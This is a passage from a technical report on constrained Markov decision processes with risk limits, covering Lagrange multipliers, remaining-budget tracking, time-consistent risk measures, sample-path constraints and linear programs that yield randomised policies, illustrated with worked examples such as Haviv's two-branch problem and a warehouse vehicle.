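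Schmid and colleagues prove this for problems with a deadline, including those with continuous states and actions. If a policy can start by randomly choosing which deterministic policy to follow, the achievable pairs of cost and safety form a convex set, and mixing two deterministic policies is enough to reach any point in it. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also proves that there is no duality gap, but does so by writing the Lagrangian as a function that is linear in the policy variables and linear in the multipliers, then applying the minimax theorem.

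For reach-avoid problems without a deadline, Wisniewski and Bujorianu state a theorem that there is no duality gap when policies are stationary and may be randomised. They assume that the process is transient outside the target and unsafe sets, and that some policy keeps the risk within the limit from every transient state, but they do not require strict feasibility. The proof works by rewriting the problem as a maximisation over a convex set of value functions and multipliers.

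The theorem has a separate multiplier for each state, however, and its proof moves these multipliers inside the sum over future visits, which is valid only if they are equal in all the states concerned. This matters in the two-branch example, where a policy that has to satisfy the limit of 0.125 from both i and j must choose a, which has a cost of 20 from j. But the bound at j cannot exceed 10, because b has a cost of 10 there and is within the limit. The result is sound for one starting state at a time, with one multiplier, and this report uses that form.

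Convexity can also fail for reasons unrelated to randomising. In a robust problem, the designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly and wants the policy to satisfy the limit under the worst plausible ones. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that the worst probabilities differ from policy to policy, which breaks convexity, so there can be a duality gap even when a strictly feasible policy exists. Fixing λ does not restore dynamic programming either, because the probabilities that are worst for cost may not be worst for risk.

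### Dynamic programming for joint chance constraints

In control engineering, a joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a run, whereas a stage-wise constraint limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step. A joint constraint depends on the whole trajectory, but the multiplier method applies once the state includes a flag for whether the run has been safe so far. Schmid and colleagues minimise the expected cost minus λ times the final value of the flag, which amounts to adding a penalty of λ once for every unsafe run.

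Without the flag, the penalty can depend on how long the system stays in the unsafe set rather than on whether it enters. An earlier method by Ono and colleagues adds a penalty of λ for every step spent in the set. It relies on Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step. Suppose one policy has a 0.1 probability of entering the set early and staying there for three steps, while another has a 0.2 probability of entering it at the last step. The expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so if the two policies otherwise cost the same, the method selects the more dangerous one for every positive λ. In a simulation of a simple steered vehicle that had to stay safe with probability 0.6, Ono's method found a policy with a cost of 5,822, and the method with the flag found one with a cost of 4,122.

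The outer search is a bisection. It keeps one price that is too low and one that is too high, solves the Bellman equation at the midpoint, and replaces whichever end the result rules out. At any stage it can mix the policies from the two ends so that the safety level is exactly as required. The extra cost of this mixture over the optimum is at most

0.25 × (initial range of λ) / 2ᴹ

after M bisections. For the two-branch example with w = 0.14, the initial range is 0 to about 333. The lower end gives b and the upper end gives a, so mixing them with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is optimal before the first bisection. Further bisections only confirm it: a sharper version of the bound, which uses the actual risks of the two policies, is 2 at the start and 0.5 after two bisections.

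*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to reach-avoid tasks and replaces the bisection with two linear programs. The flag now takes three values, for runs that have failed, are still under way or have reached the target. The first program finds the optimal λ. It maximises only the value at the initial state, so its values at other states can be too low to guide decisions, and the second program corrects them. The method then takes the policies that are equally good at the optimal λ, finds the one with the lowest cost and the safest one, and mixes the two.

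In a test that required a success probability of 0.25, the lowest-cost tied policy cost 9.30 and succeeded 24.68% of the time, and the safest cost 9.93 and succeeded 25.66% of the time. Mixing the two gave a success rate of exactly 25%, at a cost of 9.51. The policy with the highest possible success rate, 26.82%, cost 12.20, so lowering the success rate by less than two percentage points cut the cost by more than a fifth. These figures are for a model that divides the space into a coarse grid, and an exact multiplier guarantees the limit only for the model used to compute it. On the continuous system that the grid approximates, the mixture succeeded only 23.4% of the time.

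A designer who has not settled on a budget can skip the outer search and try several multipliers. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated quadcopter that earns more for staying near the centre of the room on its way to the target. A conventional controller handles the flying, which leaves dynamic programming with only two of the twelve state variables. The policy that maximised the chance of success scored −3,509 and had a measured success rate of 91%. One of the four multipliers tried improved the score to −1,367 but lowered the success rate to 86%. Trying several multipliers quickly shows the trade-off, but unless the designer also mixes policies, it misses any optimum that requires randomising, such as the one at w = 0.14.

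### Why optimal controllers give up

A multiplier method solves the problem as stated, so if the expected cost includes failed runs as well as safe ones, the incentive to fail at low cost remains.

The multiplier shows why a coin toss is optimal in the one-step example from Schmid and colleagues' 2026 paper. Doing nothing costs 0 and is never safe, while acting costs 1 and is safe half the time. With a multiplier of 2 on the probability of being unsafe, doing nothing has a total of 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, and acting has a total of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The totals are equal, so the required safety probability of 0.25 determines the mixture, which is to act half the time. Always acting would double the probability of safety, but would also raise the average cost from 0.5 to 1.

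The same thing happens in larger problems. Schmid and colleagues (2023) simulated a fishery whose managers wanted the largest catch over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a critical level with probability 0.75. Once the stock falls below that level, the run counts as unsafe whatever happens next, so the optimal policy is to catch all the remaining fish. This policy caught 130 units, compared with 122 for a policy based on Boole's inequality. It is the right policy if it doesn't matter how far the stock falls below the critical level, but few fishery managers would accept that assumption.

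The delivery robot that sometimes abandoned its trip in the 2026 paper behaved the same way. In a related test, Schmid and colleagues found that requiring a higher success rate did not change the cost of the successful runs and only reduced how often the robot stayed near its starting point. We would expect this from a mixture of two tied policies, because the requirement changes only how often each policy is used.

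### Counting only the cost of safe runs

If the total includes only the costs of safe runs, a controller has a new incentive to fail, because it can remove a high-cost run from the total by crashing. Schmid and colleagues therefore also give each run a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its cost and its contribution to the required safety. For a given multiplier λ, the best weight is 1 for a safe run with a total cost below λ and 0 for an unsafe run or one with a cost above λ. The controller then gains nothing by crashing during a run with a cost above λ, since that run already counts towards neither total.

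The weight depends on the cost of the whole run, so the state has to include the cost so far. The problem is then again a constrained Markov decision process with one limit, and the same bisection and mixing apply. Several policies can be optimal under the new objective. In the one-step example, always acting and tossing a coin are both optimal, although the first is safe half the time and the second a quarter of the time. A further optimisation picks the safest of the optimal policies.

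The change lowered the cost of the delivery robot's successful runs by about 10%. Schmid and colleagues also tested four other obstacle layouts, each with a required success probability of 0.6, and compared dynamic programming with reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from simulated runs. Average costs over 1,000 simulations were as follows.

| Layout | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new objective | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new objective | Successful runs, new objective with reinforcement learning |
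|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

Failed runs had such low costs under the standard objective because the robot hardly moved. Under the new objective, failures came from real attempts that passed close to obstacles. The new objective lowered the cost of successful runs by amounts ranging from about 1% in the simple layout to 24% among the balls. But across all runs, the new policies had higher costs in every layout, such as 12.53 compared with 9.84 in the simple one. An operator who must pay for battery use even when a robot fails to deliver may therefore have good reason to prefer the standard objective.

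In these tests, a robot failed if it didn't reach its target within 15 steps, even if it hit nothing, so a robot that gave up usually stayed safely near the start. When the constraint covers only collisions, the easiest way to fail is to collide, which makes the case for changing the objective much stronger.

Reinforcement learning did better than dynamic programming only in the simple layout. In the layout with a slit, the learned policy never used the shortcut. The learner received its reward of λ only at the end of a run in which the robot arrived, which gave it little to learn from. Schmid and colleagues therefore first trained it with a large λ to make the robot arrive as reliably as possible, then adjusted λ until the success rate was close to 0.6. They suggest that starting from this cautious policy may have left it stuck on the longer routes. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes,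 while dynamic programming needed 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ. But the robot had only two coordinates, and with the added cost variable its grid already had more than 560,000 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so dynamic programming on a grid soon becomes impossible for larger systems.

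## Can the principle be saved by tracking the remaining budget or changing the constraint?

Both remedies restore Bellman's principle. Tracking the remaining budget keeps the original guarantee but makes the computation much larger. Changing the constraint can keep the computation small, but the proposed changes either drop the limit on total risk or, in a reach-avoid problem, allow no risk at all.

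### The limit that remains at j

In the two-branch example, someone who starts at j has the whole budget of 0.125, while someone who arrives from i has a limit of 0.05 because of the risk in chain 1. Chong and colleagues call the difference, 0.075, the part of the constraint "spent" between i and j, and they call 0.05 the residual. The difference equals the amount by which the risk in chain 1 exceeds the original limit, multiplied by the odds of being in chain 1 rather than at j, which are even here.

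By the law of total probability, the same reasoning works for any state s that the process occupies at a given time with probability p:

residual limit at s = [ w − (1 − p) × (average risk of the other runs) ] / p

Runs that have already ended in an accident count as having a risk of 1. The residual limit is tighter than w if the other runs are riskier than w on average, and looser if they are safer. The division by p can make the residual limit very different from w in an unlikely state, which is why the limit in the lottery example does not restrain the few winners.

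### Does the theorem cover Haviv's example?

Chong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the original policy is optimal under the residual limit. They apply this theorem to Haviv's example, but the example does not meet those conditions.

The theorem assumes that a Bellman equation for long-run average reward holds in every state the process reaches:

g + L(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + λ × (safety margin in s) + expected value of L(s′) ]

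Here r is the reward per step, L is a bounded function and λ is the Lagrange multiplier (Chong and colleagues write μ). The safety margin is 0.125 in an ordinary state and 0.125 − 1 in a bad one. The constant g must be the same in all these states.

If we average the equation over a long stay in one chain, the terms in L cancel. So g must equal the average reward in that chain plus λ times its average safety margin. In Haviv's original version, chain 1 earns nothing and spends 0.2 of the time in bad states, while chain 2 earns 10 per step and spends 0.05 of the time in them. This gives two requirements:

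- chain 1: g = 0 + λ(0.125 − 0.2) = −0.075λ
- chain 2: g = 10 + λ(0.125 − 0.05) = 10 + 0.075λ

Both can hold only if λ = −10/0.15, or about −66.7, but the theorem requires λ to be non-negative. A single constant is natural in a unichain process, where the gain is the same from every state, but Haviv's conflict does not arise in such processes.

The conclusion still holds because the argument for a fixed multiplier does not require a common gain. In the cost version, take λ = 250, which is above 200, the value at which a and b tie. At j, the total V + 250W is 20 + 12.5 = 32.5 for a and 10 + 25 = 35 for b, so no policy from j has a total below 32.5. If a policy's risk is at most 0.05, its penalty 250W is at most 12.5, so its cost is at least 20. Action a has a cost of exactly 20 and a risk of exactly 0.05, so it is optimal under the residual limit.

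We can also reach this result without a multiplier. If some policy from j had a risk of at most 0.05 and a cost below 20, a decision maker who started at i could switch to it at j. The total risk would stay within 0.125 and the cost from i would fall below 10, so the original policy could not have been optimal. In general, this argument requires that the decision maker can switch policies on reaching j, which may not be possible if the process can return to j and only stationary policies are allowed.

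The residual limit does not help find the optimal policy, though, because it depends on the average risk of the other runs, which in most problems depends on decisions the planner has yet to make. In Haviv's example, we can calculate the limit in advance only because chain 1 has no decisions.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

The planner can choose the actions and the division of the budget together. Chen and Blankenship (2004), in *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control*, derived equations of this kind for limits on expected values. The state becomes a pair, the original state s and the remaining budget w. At each step, the decision maker picks an action and also assigns a budget w′(s′) to every state that could come next. For a risk limit, the Bellman equation is

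V(s, w) = min over a and w′ of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, w′(s′)) ]

subject to k(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) w′(s′) ≤ w.

The sums run over next states outside the target and unsafe sets, and k(s, a) is again the probability of entering the unsafe set directly. The constraint requires the probability-weighted sum of the assigned budgets to be at most the current budget minus k(s, a). A budget below the lowest risk achievable from a state is infeasible, and its value is infinite.

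At j, action a needs a budget of 0.05 and action b needs 0.1. Between these values, the decision maker can randomise, so

- V(j, w) is infinite for w below 0.05,
- V(j, w) = 20 − 200(w − 0.05) for w from 0.05 to 0.1,
- V(j, w) = 10 for w above 0.1.

Chain 1 costs nothing but needs a budget of 0.2. Starting from i with budget w, the planner must therefore satisfy 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × w′(j) ≤ w, which leaves w′(j) = 2w − 0.2. The cost from i is half of V(j, 2w − 0.2):

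| Budget at i | Budget left at j | Probability of b | Cost from j | Cost from i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.04 | – | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| 0.125 | 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

These are the same optimal policies that the multiplier method found, but the equation also gives the right mixture for a budget of 0.14. Between budgets of 0.125 and 0.15, the cost from i falls by 200 per unit of extra risk, and this rate is the multiplier.

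Bellman's principle holds for pairs of state and remaining budget. At (j, 0.05), action a is optimal whether the process started there or came from i. Haviv's two decision makers disagree because one is at (j, 0.05) and the other is at (j, 0.125). A policy defined on the original states may need memory, since the process can reach the same state with different remaining budgets.

The equation also works when randomising is not allowed. V(j, w) is then 20 for budgets from 0.05 up to but not including 0.1, and 10 for budgets of 0.1 or more. Budget tracking therefore gives an exact answer even where there is a duality gap, as there is for deterministic policies with a budget of 0.14 at i. In *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes*, Chen and Feinberg (2007) use dynamic programming to construct optimal non-randomised policies for discounted problems. In *Approximate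 Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, Chang (2023) derives a related equation for deterministic stationary policies. This equation links a constrained problem to smaller constrained problems.

For discounted problems with an infinite horizon, Chen and Blankenship prove that the update is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution and value iteration converges to it. They illustrate this with a maintenance problem for an error-prone two-state system.

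### Why subtracting past costs does not work for risk

A seemingly simpler way to track a budget is to subtract what the current run has used. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for AI agents that work over many turns. After each turn, its method deducts the steps, tokens or calls to outside software actually used, and writes the remaining budget into the text the agent reads. This makes sense for a resource that a run can use up, such as battery charge.

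Subtracting only past accidents from the budget does not work when the constraint limits the probability of an accident. No accident has happened on the way from i to j, so the vehicle arrives at j with its whole budget of 0.125 and chooses b, just as if it had solved the problem again at j with the original limit. Half of the runs enter chain 1 with the same budget of 0.125, although the lowest risk there is 0.2.

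In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) also say that tracking the exact remaining budget is enough in a deterministic environment, but that a random one requires tracking a different quantity. Their method permits an action only if some later policy could keep the expected future cost within the current budget. At j, this test permits both actions if the budget is 0.125 and only a if the budget is 0.05. So the test keeps the total risk within the limit only if the rule for updating the budget is right.

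Piunovskiy and Mao (2000), in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, avoid dividing the budget between branches. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, explains that their state combines a probability distribution over the original states with the remaining expected budget. Each action in this formulation is a rule that gives the probabilities of the original actions in every original state. In the two-branch example, the distribution after one step is half in chain 1 and half at j. Both halves share one budget of 0.125, so the planner must still take chain 1 into account and choose a.

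The current distribution over states and the chosen rule determine the next distribution, so the problem is deterministic and the planner can subtract each step's expected cost from the remaining budget. But the planner must track a probability for every original state. Piunovskiy considers the two approaches almost equal in the computation they need, with Chen and Blankenship's perhaps needing slightly less.

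### Time-consistent risk measures

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, extend the budget equation to limits on other risk measures. They replace the average of the successor budgets in the constraint with a one-step risk measure ρ, such as the mean plus a penalty for outcomes above the mean. They apply ρ at every step, working back from the end, which makes the overall measure time-consistent. This means that if two plans have the same costs up to some later stage, and the first is less risky in every state from then on, the first is also less risky at the start.

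Variance does not have this property, and limiting it can lead to strange decisions. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second costs 10. The total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, a decision maker who incurred no cost in the first stage will deliberately incur 20 instead of 10 in the second, so that every run costs 20 and the variance is zero.

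A time-consistent measure of risk does not by itself make the optimal policy time-consistent. Haviv's example already uses such a measure, the expected value, and replacing it with a more risk-averse one does not remove the conflict. Suppose ρ is the mean plus half the average upward deviation. From i, the measured risk is then about 0.203 under a and 0.229 under b, while from j it is 0.145 under b. With a limit of 0.21, someone who starts at i must still choose a, while someone who starts at j can choose b. To remove the conflict, the decision maker has to carry the remaining budget forward.

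The second paper also gives a formula for the budget. If R(s) is the risk from s under the optimal policy, the next state's budget is

w′(s′) = w + R(s′) − R(s)

In the two-branch example, this gives 0.125 + 0.05 − 0.125 = 0.05 at j and 0.2 in chain 1. Any unused budget passes in full to every successor. Like the residual limit, the formula can be used only once the optimal policy is known.

Chow and Pavone test it on the lottery example, which they credit to Haviv, although it comes from Chong and colleagues. One person in ten wins, and the limit is again 0.3. Winners get 50 units of enjoyment from squandering and 30 from saving. Losers get 20 if they buy the yacht and 10 if they don't. Chow and Pavone report that winners should save and losers should not buy the yacht, which gives an average of 12 units.

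Their equation gives a different answer. If winners squander and losers do not buy the yacht, the average share of time spent broke is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit, and average enjoyment is 14. The budget for winners is 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02, which permits squandering. Tracking the budget makes the plan consistent, but it does not prevent winners from going broke.

### The cost of an extra dimension

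Chow and Pavone's method requires two dynamic programmes. The first finds the lowest achievable risk from each state, which determines the feasible budgets. The second finds V(s, w) and is much harder, because the budget is continuous and the planner has to choose a budget for every possible next state. Chow and Pavone note that the optimisation at each step can be large and is generally not convex.

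The usual remedy is to allow only a finite grid of budgets. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints*, start the grid in each state at the lowest feasible risk and round budgets down, so rounding cannot break the limit. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that the error in the values is at most proportional to the grid spacing. But with |S| states, |A| actions and |R| grid values, there are |S||R| pairs, and in each pair there are up to |A||R| to the power |S| choices if we raise only |R| to that power:

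number of choices = |A| × |R|^|S|

Their test problem has only three states, two actions and three time steps. With 150 budget values, it has 450 state-budget pairs, and each pair has 2 × 150³ = 6.75 million possible choices of action and next budgets. Halving the grid spacing would multiply the number of choices per pair by eight. The exponent is smaller if each state has few possible successors, because the planner has to assign budgets only to states that could come next. Each further constraint needs its own budget, which increases the number of pairs and choices.

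Misra and colleagues reject this approach partly because it requires finding a feasible set at every time step in addition to solving the ordinary dynamic programme. They are right that this adds computation, but dividing the budget takes more computation than finding the feasible sets. For a limit on expected risk, the sets can be found by minimising W with ordinary dynamic programming.

When the limit is on expected risk and randomising is allowed, a Lagrange multiplier avoids most of this extra computation. V(s, w) is then convex in w, so the planner can give budget to whichever successor state reduces cost the most per unit of risk, and a single multiplier λ can coordinate these choices across all states. Budget tracking is more useful when policies must be deterministic, or when the designer needs to see how much risk remains in each state.

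### Limits that every run must satisfy

The designer can change the constraint instead of enlarging the state. A sample-path constraint requires every run, with probability one, to satisfy the limit, so a safe run cannot compensate for a dangerous one. A policy then meets the limit from the start exactly when it meets it from every state the process can reach. Haviv notes in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that such constraints therefore do not conflict with Bellman's principle.

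In the lottery example, a sample-path limit of 0.3 on the share of time spent broke would stop winners from squandering their money, however rare they are. In Haviv's example, no policy can satisfy a sample-path limit of 12.5% on the time spent in bad states, because half of the runs enter chain 1, where they spend 20% of the time in such states.

Feasibility is the main difficulty for multichain processes in general. Ross and Varadarajan (1991), in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, prove that if the constraint can be met at all, some stationary policy meets it with an average reward as close to the optimum as desired. Their algorithm splits the state space into maximal recurrent classes. Their earlier paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), shows that sample-path and expected-value constraints are equivalent for some classes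 of processes but have different feasible and optimal policies in many others.

Piunovskiy applies a similar idea to total spending. If every run must keep its spending within a limit, it is enough to add the amount spent so far to the state and assign an infinite cost to any run that exceeds the limit. Subtracting past costs is correct in this case, and the budget does not have to be divided among successors. In his example, a server can work faster at extra expense and loses money whenever it turns a customer away. When the limit applies to the undiscounted spending of each run, the only optimal policy is to work fast whenever the server is busy and the remaining money covers the expense, whereas a limit on expected discounted spending typically allows many optimal policies.

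In a reach-avoid problem, each run has either 0 or 1 accidents, so a sample-path constraint that allows at most 0.125 accidents in every run requires accidents to have probability zero. In the warehouse, both slow and fast driving would violate this constraint, and only a parked vehicle would satisfy it. Haviv's proposal makes sense for a quantity that varies within a run, such as the share of time spent in bad states, but it cannot express a tolerable probability of an irreversible accident.

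### Limits only on what a decision can affect

Chong and colleagues' own proposal is to set a separate limit for each chain that the decision maker can influence and no limit for the others. This makes b optimal from both i and j.

Such a constraint does not limit the total risk from i. If the risk in chain 1 were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the total would be 0.5, and b would still be permissible. This may be reasonable if the constraint is meant for judging the decision at j, but it no longer limits how many vehicles have accidents.

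The proposal is also hard to apply when the decision maker has partial influence over random outcomes. Suppose a precaution at i can lower the probability of entering chain 1 from 0.5 to 0.4, so that 60% of runs reach j. Under the original limit on total risk, chain 1 would use 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of the budget and leave 0.045 for the runs that reach j. The residual limit at j would be 0.045/0.6 = 0.075, which would allow b to be chosen half the time. The expected cost from i, before counting the precaution, would fall from 10 to 9, so the precaution would be worth taking at a cost of up to 1.

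Limits on separate chains give no such incentive. If chain 1 has a limit of 0.125, every policy violates it, with or without the precaution. If chain 1 has no limit, the decision maker always chooses b, and the precaution raises the expected cost from 5 to 6 because more runs reach j. The decision maker would therefore not take the precaution, although it reduces the total risk from 0.15 to 0.14.

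A better way to protect people in unlikely states is to keep the budget equation's limit on total risk and also cap the budget w′(s′) that any one state can receive. In the lottery example, a cap of 0.3 makes winners save, and average enjoyment falls from 14 to 12. Chow and Pavone reported 12 for the problem without a cap. In Haviv's example, a cap of 0.125 would have to exempt chain 1, because no decision there can bring the risk below 0.2.

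## When must the best policy randomise and remember the result?

Solving one linear programme gives the best policy for a given risk budget, with no need to search over multipliers or use a grid of budgets. The policy usually has to randomise. If every run eventually ends, the decision maker can randomise at each step without remembering earlier choices. If the process can stay safe forever without reaching the target, the decision maker may also have to remember whether they have stopped trying to reach it.

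### Counting visits

The unknowns in the linear programme are visits. For runs that always end, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the decision maker takes action a in state s before the run is over. Together, these numbers form the policy's occupation measure. The expected cost is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) and the risk is Σ k(s, a) x(s, a), where k(s, a) is again the probability of going straight into the unsafe set. The programme is to

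minimise Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- Σ x(s′, a) = α(s′) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′ outside the target and unsafe sets,
- Σ k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ w,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here α(s′) is the probability that the run starts in s′. The equation requires the expected visits to each state to equal the expected arrivals there. The limit on total risk, which does not fit into Bellman's equation, becomes one more inequality.

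In the warehouse, a slow step ends the trip with probability 0.25 and a fast step with probability 0.5. Since the trip ends exactly once, the expected numbers of slow and fast steps, x(slow) and x(fast), satisfy 0.25x(slow) + 0.5x(fast) = 1. A risk budget of 0.1 adds the limit 0.01x(slow) + 0.1x(fast) ≤ 0.1. The lowest-cost solution is 2.5 slow steps and 0.75 fast ones, with a cost of 7.25. Dividing each number by the total number of steps gives the policy, which drives fast with probability 0.75/3.25 = 3/13.

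The vehicle could also toss a biased coin once, at the start, and drive fast for the whole trip with probability 3/8 and slowly otherwise. It would average 3/8 × 2 = 0.75 fast steps and 5/8 × 4 = 2.5 slow ones. The occupation measure is the same, so the cost and the risk are too. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study when a randomised stationary policy can be split like this, so that its occupation measure is a weighted average of those of simpler policies.

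With a single risk limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. This is because a linear programme that has an optimal solution has one with no more positive unknowns than it has equations and limits. Each state the process visits needs one positive unknown, so the risk limit leaves at most one to spare. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that, in discounted problems with countably many states and M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would.

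### Why memory adds nothing when every run ends

A policy that tosses the coin once must remember the result, but in the warehouse this memory brings no benefit. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) prove a general result of this kind in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose a problem has several absorbing target sets, each with its own minimum probability of being reached. If any policy meets all the minimums, even one that uses the full history, then some randomised stationary policy also meets them.

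Their proof relies on the convexity of the set of arrival probabilities that stationary policies can guarantee. This set is convex because stationary policies correspond to solutions of a linear programme. If a policy with memory achieved a point outside the set, some weighted sum of the arrival probabilities would be higher under that policy than under any stationary one. This is impossible because maximising a weighted sum is an unconstrained problem, for which some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* obtains a similar result for costs in much larger state spaces. Under certain continuity and finiteness conditions, a randomised stationary policy achieves the optimum of the linear programme.

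The expected numbers of visits must be finite, but a process that waits forever makes infinitely many. Etessami and colleagues avoid this problem by altering any policy that has lost all chance of reaching a target, so that it has some chance again. This alteration is harmless when the only requirements are minimum probabilities of reaching targets. It can violate a limit on risk, however, because a parked vehicle that starts moving again may reach the dock but may also hit someone.

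### Two sets of variables for runs that never end

When runs can last forever, long-run shares of time replace expected visits. Let z(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the process is in state s and the decision maker takes action a. If the target and unsafe sets are absorbing, the total share of time in the target equals the probability of reaching it.

These shares alone do not define the problem. A vehicle that spends all its time at the dock has perfectly balanced arrivals and departures, but this does not show that a vehicle starting in the aisle can get there. The programme therefore has a second set of variables, y(s, a), which connect the starting state to the places where the process settles:

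maximise Σ z(s, a) over the target set

subject to

- Σ z(s′, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) z(s, a) for every state s′,
- Σ z(s′, a) + Σ y(s′, a) = α(s′) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) y(s, a) for every state s′,
- Σ z(s, a) ≥ δ over all states outside the unsafe set,
- z(s, a) ≥ 0 and y(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equation with z alone keeps the long-run shares in balance. In the equation with both y and z, any probability that starts in s′ or flows into it must either settle there, counted in z, or move on, counted in y. If the process only passes through a state, z is zero there and the equation becomes the earlier one for expected visits, with y in place of x.

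*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) describes the same division for problems without constraints. The decision maker must steer the process towards the best region that the process can never leave, and then perform well there. Roughly, y describes the steering and z the long-run behaviour.

According to *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012), Denardo and Fox proposed the programme without the safety limit in 1968. Cyrus Derman complained in his 1970 textbook that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of this version. Hordijk and Kallenberg published one in 1979, showing how to read an optimal deterministic policy directly from a solution.

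Their method does not carry over to problems with constraints. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1984), in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, found that an optimal policy for a constrained multichain problem is in general randomised and not stationary. They also gave an algorithm for computing one and conditions under which a stationary policy is enough.

### A stationary policy tries too often or not at all

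Omidi and colleagues show this for reach-avoid problems with an example that has three states: a start, an absorbing target and an absorbing unsafe state. At the start, the decision maker can wait, which changes nothing, or try. A try leaves the process where it is with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it leads to the unsafe state with probability β and to the target with probability 1 − β. With β = 0.2, each try has a 0.08 chance of reaching the target and a 0.02 chance of ending in the unsafe state. The safety level is δ = 0.84, so the risk can be at most 0.16.

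Each try adds 0.02 to the risk, so the limit allows eight tries on average. No stationary policy gives that average. If the decision maker tries with any fixed positive probability at each step, the tries continue until the process leaves the start, which takes ten tries on average and gives a risk of 0.2. Lowering the probability only spreads the ten tries over a longer period. The only stationary policy within the limit is never to try, so the process never reaches the target.

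A lottery policy solves the problem. The decision maker tosses a biased coin once, then either tries at every step (with probability 0.8) or waits forever (with probability 0.2). This policy makes 0.8 × 10 = 8 tries on average and reaches the target with probability 8 × 0.08 = 0.64. No policy can do better, because none can average more than eight tries without breaking the limit.

| Policy at the start | Reaches target | Enters unsafe state | Waits forever |
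|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Try with the same positive probability at every step | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Toss once: always try (0.8) or never try (0.2) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Try for 15 steps, then wait forever | 0.635 | 0.159 | 0.206 |

The last row (not from the paper) involves no randomising. A decision maker with a clock can stop after 15 tries and lose less than half a percentage point, which making a sixteenth try with probability 0.29 recovers. In this example, most of the benefit comes from being able to stop for good, and randomising only uses up the last of the budget.

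As in problems with a deadline, the decision maker can keep count of the steps instead of remembering the lottery's result. Omidi and colleagues note that this holds for every lottery policy. In this example, the decision maker would try with probability 0.8 at first, 0.58 after ten steps and 0.02 after fifty.

### How much a stationary policy can lose

Omidi and colleagues prove that restricting the choice to stationary policies can reduce the probability of reaching the target by an amount arbitrarily close to one. They use the same three states with a smaller β and set the risk limit at β(1 − β), just below β. Any stationary policy that ever tries has a risk of β, which exceeds the limit, so the best stationary policy never reaches the target. A policy that holds one lottery at the start and tries with probability 1 − β has exactly the permitted risk and reaches the target with probability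 (1 − β)², which approaches one as β shrinks.

For a loss of 0.99, β must be about 0.501%, which makes the limit about 0.499%. The stationary policy fails completely because always trying exceeds this limit by less than 0.003 percentage points. Relaxing the limit by that amount would permit always trying, which reaches the target 99.5% of the time. The theorem is correct, but a loss this extreme occurs only when the limit is slightly too strict to allow always trying. A designer whose software recommends never trying should check whether a slightly looser limit changes the answer.

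### One random switch

The linear programme gives the best achievable probability, but the designer still has to turn z and y into a policy. For the three-state example, the solution is

- z = 0.2 for waiting at the start, 0.64 for the target and 0.16 for the unsafe state,
- y = 8 for trying at the start.

Some runs pass through the start state on their way to the target or the unsafe state, and others stay there forever. The policy should try in the first group and wait in the second, but a stationary policy must use the same action probabilities at the start state in both.

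Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two roles with a single random switch between two stationary policies. Before the switch, the decision maker chooses actions in proportion to y, and afterwards in proportion to z. (If the relevant variables are all zero in some state, the other set takes their place.) On each visit to a state s before the switch, the probability of switching is

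z(s) / (z(s) + y(s)),

where z(s) and y(s) are totals over the actions in s. If z(s) is zero, there is no switch in that state. The decision maker never switches back, so one bit of memory is enough.

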